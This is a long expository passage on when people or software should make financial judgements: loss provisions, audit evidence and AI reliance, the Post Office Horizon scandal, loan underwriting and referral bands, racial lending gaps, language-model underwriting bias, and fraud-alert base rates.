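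These figures do not show that AI caused the differences. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2024), the study's registration, points out that the firms had chosen to use AI, and a well-run firm may both buy new software early and close its books quickly. The researchers therefore planned a randomised experiment. In a pilot, accountants using AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. The 12% is a weaker result than it sounds, because a very detailed ledger can still have costs in the wrong places.

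The software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that experienced accountants stepped in more often when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions the software had flagged as uncertain. Experienced accountants also used AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals. A firm that sends uncertain entries for human review should therefore choose the reviewers carefully, because junior staff, though the cheapest, seem to add the least.

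### How judgement enters a provision for bad debts

Some of the mill's customers will not pay, and both international and US accounting rules require the mill to record the loss it expects, called a provision, before anyone defaults. The usual method groups unpaid invoices by how late they are and applies a loss rate to each group.

| Status of the invoices | Customers owe | Loss rate | Provision |
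|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | £300,000 | 1% | £3,000 |
| 1–30 days late | £120,000 | 3% | £3,600 |
| 31–90 days late | £50,000 | 10% | £5,000 |
| More than 90 days late | £30,000 | 40% | £12,000 |
| Total | £500,000 | | £23,600 |

Software can do everything in this table, including working out the loss rates from past invoices, but somebody had to choose which years of invoices to use. Suppose the rates are a five-year average, and losses in the last two years ran at twice that level. Using only those two years would double the provision to £47,200. The mill's accountant has to decide whether those two years were bad luck or a lasting change, which nobody can tell from the past invoices.

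Then there is the bakery chain that owes the mill £60,000. None of it is due yet, so the table counts it at 1%, or £600. The mill's sales manager has heard that the chain is closing shops and thinks the mill will lose half the money. If the accountant believes this, the provision becomes

£23,600 − £600 + £30,000 = £53,000

The mill's profit is £400,000 before the provision, and £376,400 or £347,000 after it, depending on the version. Auditors often take 5% of profit before tax as a starting point for materiality, the size at which an error could change a reader's decision. That would be roughly £19,000 here, so the £29,400 difference between the versions is material. If the mill's bank can call in its loan when profit falls below £350,000, the managers also have a strong reason to dismiss the sales manager's news as gossip.

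The studies of formulas and experts suggest that the table should be the default and that any departure from it should need a specific reason, such as the bakery chain, rather than a general feeling that customers will pay. Software can help by showing how the provision changes under each assumption and by comparing past provisions with what customers later failed to pay. One bad guess proves little, but five years of provisions that were all too low suggest bias. A director should choose the assumptions and write down why before seeing their effect on profit. This is hard to enforce, since anyone who knows the business can guess whether they will raise or lower it.

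Test scores do not yet show how well AI would make such choices. *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark for reconciling documents, covers leases, tax and foreign exchange but leaves out judgements about materiality. *APEX-Accounting* leaves out external reporting and audit.

### Disclosure and the signature

Published accounts come with notes that explain the figures. Software can check that a number in a note matches the ledger and that every compulsory note is included. Deciding whether a company should disclose that it depends on one financially weak customer, or warn that it might not survive the year, takes judgement. A language model can draft either note, but the managers may prefer a vaguer one, which is a reason for the auditor to see the draft before they soften it.

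The last step is sign-off, which in the United States falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a response to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report personally. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and must tell the auditors about serious weaknesses in them and any fraud involving management.

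Section 404 requires management to assess internal controls over financial reporting, such as limits on who can post an entry, and publish the result every year. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on these controls.

Neither section requires the two officers to look at individual entries, so a company could automate its whole ledger and still comply. This is a human-in-command arrangement in which the humans are named officers. Because they certify only "to their knowledge", an officer who knows little could honestly certify a great deal, but the duty to assess controls partly closes that gap. If an agent posts entries, management has to be able to show who can change the agent's instructions, which accounts it can reach and how somebody would trace a wrong entry. A company that cannot show this is not ready to let the agent post entries, even if the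 agent is accurate.

### Evidence and scepticism in an audit

An auditor gives an outside opinion on whether accounts contain material errors or fraud. Auditing standards require "sufficient appropriate" evidence for that opinion, meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. To test whether customers owe the mill £500,000, an auditor might write to a sample of them and look for their payments in January's bank statements.

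Software helps auditors far more with the amount of evidence than with its quality. It can examine all 10,000 of a mill's sales invoices where an auditor would have picked 60. But if the sales director invented some customers, the false invoices will match false orders in the same system, and examining all of them adds no evidence that the sales were real. A letter to a customer's real address might provide some. Auditing standards also require professional scepticism, a questioning attitude that includes looking critically at the evidence and staying alert to signs of error or fraud. A sceptical auditor would ask, for example, why so many of the new customers share a postcode.

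The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, has a rule on electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes on to its auditor, such as a file of bank transactions. The auditor has to consider how the company handled the information and whether anyone could have altered it. The PCAOB (2025) published worked examples of how to apply the rule.

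Auditors can also be sceptical of the wrong thing. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested how auditors respond when their own firm's AI contradicts a client. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details. The 170 participants were audit seniors at the four largest accounting firms, with about four years of experience on average. Each imagined auditing a bank's provision for loan losses. Evidence from the audit firm suggested that the provision was too low and that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The evidence was the same for everyone, except that half the auditors were told it came from the firm's human specialists and half were told it came from its AI system.

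Auditors with human specialists proposed larger corrections than those with the AI when the bank had used a systematic method that updated the value of the property behind its loans with market data. The average corrections were $19.8 million with human specialists and $11.2 million with the AI. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' opinions, the averages were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

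The result is troubling because, in applying its method, the bank's management had used only the two of three commercial property price indices that gave the highest values. The choice of indices was slanted, but the procedure that followed was mechanical and looked objective enough to make auditors discount good evidence against it. The same could happen with the mill's table of loss rates.

The result is not very robust. The researchers excluded 29 of the 199 participants for failing questions about what they had read, and the main effect is no longer statistically significant if everyone is included. Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit, so today's auditors may well react differently. However, later experiments point to similar reactions. Gies College of Business (2025) summarises work by two of the same researchers, Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla, in which reliance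 on an algorithm's estimate depended partly on how the firm described the algorithm's ability to adapt. Gies College of Business (2026) describes another study, which found that auditors who feel that AI threatens the adequacy of their skills defensively discount good AI-based advice.

Regulators worry at least as much about the opposite reaction, that auditors will trust AI too much. George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said that AI could improve audits but might also erode auditors' critical thinking, scepticism and judgement, as Accounting Today reported. The same auditor might accept an AI's summary of a contract without checking it, then dismiss an estimate from the AI that is inconvenient. In both cases the auditor judges the evidence by its source or its convenience instead of testing it.

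The most developed guidance comes from the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) sorts the risks to audit quality into three kinds. First, the output may be deficient, for example because the tool invents or omits something. Second, people may misuse a good output. Third, the audit firm's method may fall short of the standards even when the tool works and staff use it as intended. The FRC's example of misuse is an AI tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises the sections it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract will miss the rest.

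The FRC uses "human in the loop" for anyone who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's work while it is running, possibly only at certain control points. Because this does not require a person to approve every decision, two audit firms could both report a human in the loop and have very different amounts of human control. The FRC also warns that a person at a control point may lack the technical knowledge to decide well or may show automation bias.

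The FRC states in its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), that the human auditor is always accountable and that the guidance does not change this. It describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator, and as a record of good practice rather than a response to faults it had found in audits.

In the United States, existing standards still largely govern the use of AI in audits, according to CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants. In 2026 the PCAOB, under a new chairman, asked the public what its priorities should be, including how it should use AI in its own work to protect investors. Comments were due by 15 May, according to Mondaq. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that the board received dozens of letters and that AI was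 near the top of the concerns. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) notes that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many other countries use, listed a "focus on technology" in its January 2026 newsletter. The international board's existing standards already require sufficient appropriate evidence and professional scepticism, whether a junior or an AI agent does the work.

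### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, is the clearest case of what can happen when an institution trusts its software over the people who use it, even though the system contained no AI.

In 1999 the Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the computer company ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, used it to record every transaction, from stamp sales to pension payments. At the end of each accounting period they counted their cash and compared it with the amount Horizon calculated they should have. If they had less, the Post Office generally made them pay the difference.

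Some of the differences did not exist. In one fault, found at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland in 2015, a screen stayed open after a subpostmaster had recorded a delivery of cash, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. Horizon counted one delivery of £8,000 four times, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000.

In accounting terms, this was a failed reconciliation, which shows only that one of two records is wrong. The Post Office treated it as proof that the cash was wrong. It told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such problems, and a person in a single branch had no way to check. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction logs. For years the Post Office also denied that anyone outside a branch could change its records, although Fujitsu staff could.

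A subpostmaster who disputed a figure still had to declare the accounts in order before starting the next period. Some signed accounts they believed to be wrong, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting. The signature was supposed to show that a responsible person had checked the figures, but it moved the blame for the system's errors onto people who had no power to correct them.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. In 2010, a jury found Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, guilty of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Lee Castleton in Bridlington lost a civil case over a shortfall of about £26,000. The court held that he had to prove his signed accounts wrong, and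 legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

In 2019, 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, won in the High Court, where Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon's faults could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament cancelled most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with an Act in 2024, and the Scottish Parliament passed its own. The public inquiry found, in the first volume of its report in July 2025, that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

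A rule of evidence had helped the prosecutors. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the requirement. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Defendants can challenge the presumption, but the evidence they need is usually in the logs and fault reports, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held in these cases.

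The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025 on how to change the presumption, which was still in force. A duty to prove that every computer works would bring back the problem that led to the repeal, and few people want a full technical inquiry every time a prosecutor produces a text message. A narrower duty would fit the Horizon cases better. Anyone relying on a figure that software calculated would have to hand over the logs and the list of known faults before a court gives the figure any weight.

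## When should a person decide who gets credit?

The flour mill's accountant had to estimate which existing customers would fail to pay. A lender makes the same kind of estimate before lending, when no second record can confirm it. Refusals are even harder to check, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Software already makes many of these decisions alone. The Financial Stability Board reports in its June 2026 draft that several banks use models to approve or decline credit applications, particularly for credit cards and car loans.

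### Cut-offs and referral bands

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend and on what terms. An automated underwriting system compares an applicant's probability of default with a cut-off, like the 6% limit at which the baker's bank broke even. That bank expected to lose £9,400 on a default. If a default costs only £5,000 on average and a repaid loan still earns £600, the expected profit at a probability of default p is

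(1 − p) × 600 − p × 5,000 = 600 − 5,600p

This is positive as long as p is below 600/5,600, or about 10.7%.

The cut-off also changes with the price of the loan. If a legal cap on interest rates reduced the £600 to £400, the cut-off would fall to 400/5,400, or 7.4%. The software would then refuse some people it would have accepted before the cap, even though they were no riskier.

A bank expects to gain or lose little by lending to applicants near the approval cut-off, so a little extra information can change the right decision. Lenders therefore often refer these cases to a person. For example, software might approve applicants whose estimated risk of default is below 8%, refuse those above 14%, and leave the rest to a loan officer.

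Whether that band makes sense depends on how accurate the officer is and how much her reviews cost. Suppose she spots 60% of the applicants who would default, turns away 10% of those who would repay, and costs the bank £185 per case. The bank's expected profit per applicant is as follows, compared with £0 for a refusal.

| Probability of default | Lend without review | Send to the officer |
|---|---|---|
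| 2% | £488 | £304 |
| 8% | £152 | £152 |
| 10.7% | £0 | £83 |
| 14% | −£184 | −£1 |
| 20% | −£520 | −£153 |

Her review pays for itself only when an applicant's risk of default is between 8% and 14%. At 8% the bank does equally well with or without her, and at 14% it does about as well by refusing the loan. At 2% the defaults she prevents barely make up for the good customers she turns away, so the bank gains almost nothing for the £185 it spends. If she spotted only 30% of future defaulters, her review would lose the bank about £78 even on an applicant exactly at the cut-off, and the bank would do best to have no review band.

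A bank cannot easily tell how good a loan officer's decisions are, because it sees which of the applicants she approved default but not which of those she refused would have repaid. It could estimate how many would have repaid by lending to a small random sample of the applicants she wanted to refuse, though this would cost money.

Outside the band, lenders decide by the score alone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be the decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In many countries, applicants who are refused credit have a right to be told why.

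### What suppliers add to a score

A loan officer can predict repayment better than a credit score only if she knows something the score leaves out. University of Michigan News' *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives everyday examples of this soft information, such as how secure a borrower's job is and whether a large expense is coming up.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, ran a randomised trial of whether using private information about customers improves lending. An earlier draft, *Machine + Man* (2019), gives the details. The 428 lenders were firms that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. They all used Credit2B, a service whose machine-learning model scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends how much credit to allow. In late 2018 the researchers gave about half the firms an on-screen slider so that staff could raise or lower the recommended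 amount if they had private information about the customer. The other firms saw the recommendation as before.

Firms with the slider departed further from the model, and late payment by their customers fell 13% more than in the control group. Nearly all the improvement came from customers that were private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. Firms without the slider did just as well with listed companies and with private companies that used social media.

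Staff moved credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. These larger corrections were in the customer's favour, although people usually defend the loan officer as someone who spots hidden bad risks.

The trial is good evidence that discretion can help, but the researchers followed payments for only two months and measured only a mild form of default, bills up to 30 days late. They also did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. The control group was never fully automated, since lenders in the sample departed from the recommended amount by 62% on average. The trial therefore compares more discretion with less, and does not show what would happen if a bank allowed none.

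Discretion worked differently when several suppliers were competing for the same customer. In the draft's results, firms with the slider then had more late payments than the control group, but their total orders grew 68% more. Staff may have knowingly accepted slower payment to win sales. The model predicts only whether a customer will pay on time, so a lender judging its staff's overrides has to know whether they were trying to avoid late payments or win sales.

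### Car loans assigned at random

The underwriter of an American car loan usually doesn't meet the borrower, unlike a supplier, who may talk to its customer every week. The car dealer sends the application to several finance companies, which bid for the loan. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large finance company that in 2013 began randomly assigning each application to a human underwriter or to software that fully replaced the underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans, mostly to people with poor credit.

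With the software, profit rose by 10.2%, from 26.4% to about 29.1% of the money invested, and the default rate fell by 6.8%, from 23.5% to about 21.9%. Part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher. Higher rates make loans harder to repay, so they cannot explain the fall in defaults. But the experiment measured the benefit to the lender, and borrowers who would have repaid either way were worse off with the software.

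The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the human underwriters' results got much worse, while the software's stayed fairly stable. This casts doubt on the rule, common among banks, of automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to a person.

This is compatible with the suppliers' trial, because a case can be hard for two reasons. A car buyer with a low credit score, high debts and an old bankruptcy has a complicated file, but it contains the relevant facts, and software is better than people at combining them. A private company with no public accounts has a file with little information, and somebody who knows the owner can add to it. A referral band based only on the probability of default does not separate these two kinds of case. A bank could refer applicants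 to a person when their files lack information, and let software decide cases that are complicated but well documented.

The car-loan experiment also shows how incentives affect the way underwriters use their discretion. For high-risk borrowers, the company restricted loans of more than 125% of the car's value. According to Jansen and colleagues, its underwriters earned a monthly commission and had to outbid other lenders to win a loan. They approved a cluster of risky loans just below the limit. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The underwriters were following the rule, so a manager checking individual files for breaches would have found none.

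### When overrides lose money

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese company that has tried three ways of deciding on loans to small businesses. Loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and software made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have decided after reading the software's recommendation. The company brought people back because a cap on interest rates had led the software to refuse too many applicants. The cut-off in the example fell from 10.7% to 7.4% for the same reason.

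An officer now spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer can then change the amount, the interest rate or the length of the loan, or approve a loan the software would refuse. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the software's recommendations would have earned. The officers did better in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the money lent.

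The loan officers did better when their notes recorded soft information, such as relatives who would help with repayments or an innocent explanation for a lawsuit. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had no experience of the borrower's industry, or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse in the half hour before dinner and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. In the researchers' statistical model, measures of fatigue and complexity accounted for 38% of the explanatory power, connections and targets for 14%, and soft information for 10%.

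The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the officers. It covers only loans they approved, so it misses any money they saved by refusing applicants the software would have accepted. They also approved 61% of these loans against the software's recommendation, so much of the comparison rests on loans the software would not have made.

In July 2024 the company began to include the default rate of an officer's past loans explicitly in his evaluation. After the change, soft information added more to profit and personal connections did less harm, but fatigue and complexity did more harm, perhaps because officers were trying harder on every file. A company that wants careful judgement has to give officers time for it by referring fewer cases to them.

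The instructions loan officers receive may also affect their decisions. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports on a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

### Racial gaps in lending

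It is usually hard to tell whether a lender refused someone because of race or because of risk. The Paycheck Protection Program, which the US government set up in 2020 to help small businesses through the pandemic, removed that difficulty. Private lenders made more than $800 billion in loans, all guaranteed by the government, and the size of each loan depended on the firm's payroll. Lenders had no credit risk to assess, but they received far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve.

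Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that 26.5% of the Paycheck Protection Program loans from highly automated online lenders went to Black-owned businesses, compared with 3.3% of those from small banks. Much of the difference arose because automated lenders could afford to make smaller loans and served areas with few bank branches. But when some small banks automated their processing during the programme, their share of loans to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks that did not automate.

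Further evidence comes from an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to lenders more or less at random. Automated online lenders were equally likely to fund firms whatever the owner's race, but at conventional lenders Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get the loan. The software in this programme mostly checked payrolls and processed forms, so the results are a strong argument for removing people from routine processing. Nobody had to predict default, so the results do not show that software predicts it fairly.

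Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that discrimination led US lenders to reject between 0.74 and 1.3 million mortgage applications from minority borrowers from 2009 to 2015. They found no discrimination in approvals by online lenders that used algorithms.

Removing the loan officer seems to have ended unequal approvals but not unequal interest rates. Bartlett and colleagues (2022) studied loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take over the risk of default for a fee based on the loan's features. If two borrowers pay different rates on loans with the same features, the lender's risk cannot be the reason. In the final version of their paper, they estimated the extra cost to Black and Latino borrowers at more than $450 million a year. Online lenders had gaps similar to other lenders'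 on these loans, but smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. One possible reason for the unequal rates is that pricing software can charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around, without any information about their race.

Other researchers think discrimination by mortgage officers is now less common. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compares lenders' decisions with the output of government underwriting software that does not use race. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Differences in risk explained all but 1 to 2 percentage points of the gap, and part of that remainder reflected risks the researchers could not observe directly. On this estimate, automating approvals today would remove much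 less unfairness than the figures for 2009 to 2015 suggest.

More accurate models can also widen gaps between groups. Suppose a simple model gives two applicants a 10% chance of default each, and a more flexible, more accurate one gives them 6% and 14%. The first applicant now gets a cheaper loan, and the second pays more or is refused. If members of one group are more often rated like the second applicant, that group fares worse under the new model, even though the model never uses race.

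*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. According to a summary of the research, approvals would probably rise in every group, but average loan prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. These results are calculations about a possible market, not observations of what lenders did.

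A flexible model might produce such a gap by inferring an applicant's race from other variables, or by describing the relationship between income, debt and default more precisely. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the second cause, so deleting variables that stand in for race would do little to narrow the gap. Reviews by a loan officer would do little either, because the officer sees only one applicant with a correct figure of 14%. Before the bank chooses a model, somebody has to compare the two and decide whether the gain in accuracy justifies the wider gap.

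### When the model depends on the people it replaces

Software learns from loans that people have already screened, which can make the software look better than it is. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and ten of them would default. Loan officers interview everyone and refuse five of those ten. The bank's records then show five defaults among 95 loans, so a model based on those records gives applicants with that score a 5.3% chance of default. If the bank relies on the model and stops the interviews, all 100 applicants get a loan and 10% default.

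Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that something similar happened before the US mortgage crisis of 2007–2008. Lenders were selling investors a growing share of their subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Investors saw the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, but they could not verify what a loan officer had learned in conversation. They therefore would not pay for that information, and lenders had little reason to keep collecting it.

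According to the 2009 draft by Rajan and colleagues, those two facts explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. A model based on loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults on later loans. Its errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans and little paperwork, the people a lender would have learned the most about from a conversation.

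The model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when house prices were rising, so falling prices probably don't explain all of its error. When the researchers took house prices into account and updated the model with more recent loans, about half the error remained. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe the conversations that lenders no longer had, but it fits the theory well.

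A bank that is about to remove its loan officers can make the same mistake today. Testing the model on past loans would not reveal the problem, because officers screened those too. To find it, the bank would have to approve a limited number of new loans without screening and wait to see how many borrowers default.

Restricting software can also keep people from getting credit. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied a major US mortgage underwriting system that had limited its automated evaluation of some applicants because of poor data. When it dropped the limits, more people got mortgages and credit risk did not noticeably change.

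### Language models as underwriters

The models discussed so far learned from loans that borrowers did or did not repay. A language model can assess a loan application without any such training. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested this with Gemma 3, a fairly small Google model whose weights anyone can download. The basic version, before training to follow instructions, approved every mortgage application regardless of the credit score. When the task was instead to rate applications from 0 to 9, the ratings rose with the credit score. The model could therefore rank applicants but had no sensible cut-off for approval, which is unsurprising because the cut-off depends on what the bank earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default.

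In the paper's main test, applicants with typically Black and typically White names had the same approval rates. The paper nevertheless reports bias in the model's internal workings, which a bank would miss if it compared only approval rates.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked other language models to set mortgage rates for applicants who were identical except for their stated race. With a short description of the applicant, three models produced a racial gap in rates at least as large as the 0.131 percentage points that earlier research had found in human decisions. With a longer description, four of five models produced a larger gap than the one that remained in the human decisions after accounting for other differences. These models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, are now old. A lender could also leave out the applicant's race, although names and addresses often strongly suggest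 it.

A name alone can affect the early stages of an application. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents on preparing a mortgage file. In one task, an agent lists the bank statement deposits that may have come from abroad. The researchers added transfers that differed only in the sender's name. The seven models flagged 15.7% of the transfers from English names, and the researchers describe the bias against non-English names as extreme. Models from the Chinese companies behind Kimi and DeepSeek had a similar bias when the names were Chinese.

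An agent that prepares loan files doesn't refuse applications, but it raises queries that the applicant has to answer and the loan officer then sees. Even if a person makes every final decision, some applicants will have had to explain ordinary deposits because of a relative's surname. The bank therefore needs to test file preparation separately from approvals.

### Two banks' own figures

The Financial Stability Board describes two uses of AI in lending to small businesses. The banks presumably supplied the results. A medium-sized regional bank built an "AI Approver Assistant", which extracts figures from a firm's documents and drafts the credit proposal. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The tool matched manual reviewers at finding inconsistencies and possible fraud in all the test cases, but the Board does not say how many there were.

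The tool extracted financial data with "over 80% accuracy", which could leave almost one figure in five wrong. Staff who approve the loans rated more than 70% of the generated text as valuable reference material. They still make the decision, but a wrong debt figure is easy to overlook in a well-written proposal, and checking every figure against the original documents would use up much of the time the tool saves. The bank should probably have a person check the data when it is extracted, as well as approve the loan.

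The other bank, a large regional one, uses machine learning after making a loan. The model alerts staff when a small firm's cash flow shows early signs of trouble. In 2022 it flagged over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble with repayments. Staff contacted the firms and offered help such as a new repayment schedule, and more than 80% of the flagged borrowers avoided default.

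Both figures leave out false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 borrowing firms are heading for default, and the model flags 190 of them (95%) along with 1,000 healthy firms. Then 1,000 of the 1,190 flagged firms, or 84%, would have avoided default even if nobody had called them. The bank's programme may well have worked, but to show this the bank would need to compare flagged firms that received help with similar ones that did not.

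The arrangement still makes sense, because the alert leads only to a phone call. A healthy firm loses a few minutes, and a struggling one can tell the bank something its account does not show. If the same alert automatically reduced a firm's overdraft, a false alarm could push a healthy firm into default.

### Which loans to refer

For credit cards and small personal loans, a routine referral band is hard to justify. A loan that earns £40 cannot pay for a £185 review, and an officer who has never met the applicant can add little. Software can decide these cases, provided applicants can get wrong data corrected.

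Car loans made through dealers, including complicated ones, are also suitable for full automation. If a lender keeps human underwriters, it should not let those who are paid for winning loans also set the price. It should also check whether the software's extra profit comes from better selection or from charging more to people who would have repaid anyway.

Software can assess the risk of a standard mortgage at least as consistently as a loan officer. Some applicants, such as a self-employed builder who has just returned from a year of illness, have income that the form does not describe properly. A person should examine their evidence of income and be able to change the result. Mortgages are also large enough that a refused applicant deserves a hearing. Unequal interest rates become visible only when somebody compares thousands of loans, so they need a different kind of human control.

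Government-guaranteed loans with fixed terms, like those offered during the pandemic, leave lenders almost nothing to judge. Their staff are more useful helping firms supply missing documents than choosing which application to process next.

Discretion can help most in lending to small private firms, whether by banks or suppliers. The bank should refer a firm to a loan officer when its file contains little information, and ask the officer to write down the specific fact that justifies any override of the score. It should judge the officer by how the loans turn out and limit how many cases he decides in a day. The baker whose street the council dug up belongs in this group. Her officer can confirm the roadworks, find out when they will end and look at her sales from before they began. If he can say only that she seems honest and hard-working, the Chinese evidence gives the bank little reason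 to expect his override to beat the score.

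## Who should decide on a blocked payment, a suspicious transaction or a closed account?

Suppose the baker gets her loan after all and sends a £9,000 deposit to an oven maker she has never paid before. A loan officer could spend half an hour on her application, but her bank has only seconds to decide whether this payment is fraudulent. EU law, for example, requires an instant euro transfer to arrive within ten seconds. Software therefore has to make the first decision, and a person can only get involved after it has sent or stopped the money.

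### From a payment to a closed account

Monitoring software first compares each payment with the customer's habits and with known frauds, and raises an alert if something looks wrong. To prevent fraud, it has to do this before the money leaves, so it also takes the first action itself, which may be to hold the payment, refuse it or ask the customer to confirm it. Checks for money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from) can often wait until after the payment, because the pattern may only appear over several weeks.

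An investigator then reviews the alert, which can take ten minutes or much longer. She reads the account's history, perhaps asks the customer for an invoice, and either closes the alert or passes it on. If the transaction still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the national financial intelligence unit, the public body that receives such reports. A Dutch bank must report as soon as the first handler or compliance officer judges that laundering may be involved, according to Affourtit, a lawyer's note on a Rotterdam court ruling. A backlog of unread alerts therefore delays the reports too.

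The bank also decides whether to keep the customer. It may freeze an account quickly while it investigates, but it rarely needs to close one within seconds. Wrongly stopping a baker's deposit on an oven might delay the oven by a day, while wrongly closing her business account would leave her unable to pay her staff. A payment wrongly released to a thief is also hard to recover, because the thief will soon move the money on.

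### Why most alerts are false

Fraud is rare, and this limits what any detector can do. Suppose that 0.02% of 1,000,000 payments, or 200, are fraudulent. The bank's detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments, which sounds quite accurate. The number of alerts is

0.90 × 200 + 0.005 × 999,800 = 180 + 4,999 = 5,179

Of these alerts, 180, or 3.5%, are frauds. Reviewing every alert for ten minutes would take about 860 hours, a week's work for 23 analysts. Most of the alerts are false because there are about 5,000 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate on legitimate payments produces far more alerts than the frauds do.

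Catching more fraud barely changes this. Flagging fewer honest payments changes it a great deal.

| Detector | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Share of alerts that are fraud | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 180 | 4,999 | 3.5% | 863 |
| Catches 99% of frauds | 198 | 4,999 | 3.8% | 866 |
| Flags 0.05% of honest payments | 180 | 500 | 26% | 113 |

False alarms are not spread evenly across customers. At the first detector's average rate, a customer who makes 40 payments a month would get two or three a year. But someone who pays the same landlord and supermarket every month may never get one, while a trader with irregular income and relatives abroad may get one every few weeks.

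Human review helps less than one might expect. Suppose a detector flags 180 frauds and 5,000 honest payments, and an analyst correctly identifies 80% of the frauds and 90% of the honest payments. She stops 144 frauds but also 500 honest payments, so more than three quarters of the payments she blocks are honest. She releases the other 36 frauds, and never sees the 20 that the detector missed. An analyst who released every flagged payment without looking would be right 96.5% of the time, so a bank cannot use the share of correct decisions to tell whether its analysts are paying attention.

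The size of the payment matters too. If an analyst costs £30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs £5. With a 3.5% chance of fraud, reviewing a payment before releasing it is worth the cost only above about £144, even if the analyst never makes a mistake. For a £12 card payment, it is much cheaper to ask the customer.

A message to the customer's phone works well against a stolen card, because customers can usually say at once whether they are in the shop where the card is being used. It works badly when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to send the money, because the customer will confirm the payment. A baker sending £9,000 for an oven, for example, may sincerely believe in a maker that does not exist. A phone call from an analyst who asks how she found the firm may do more good than another request to confirm the payment, and the bank can afford to make that call for a transfer of this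 size.

### Approving rules instead of payments

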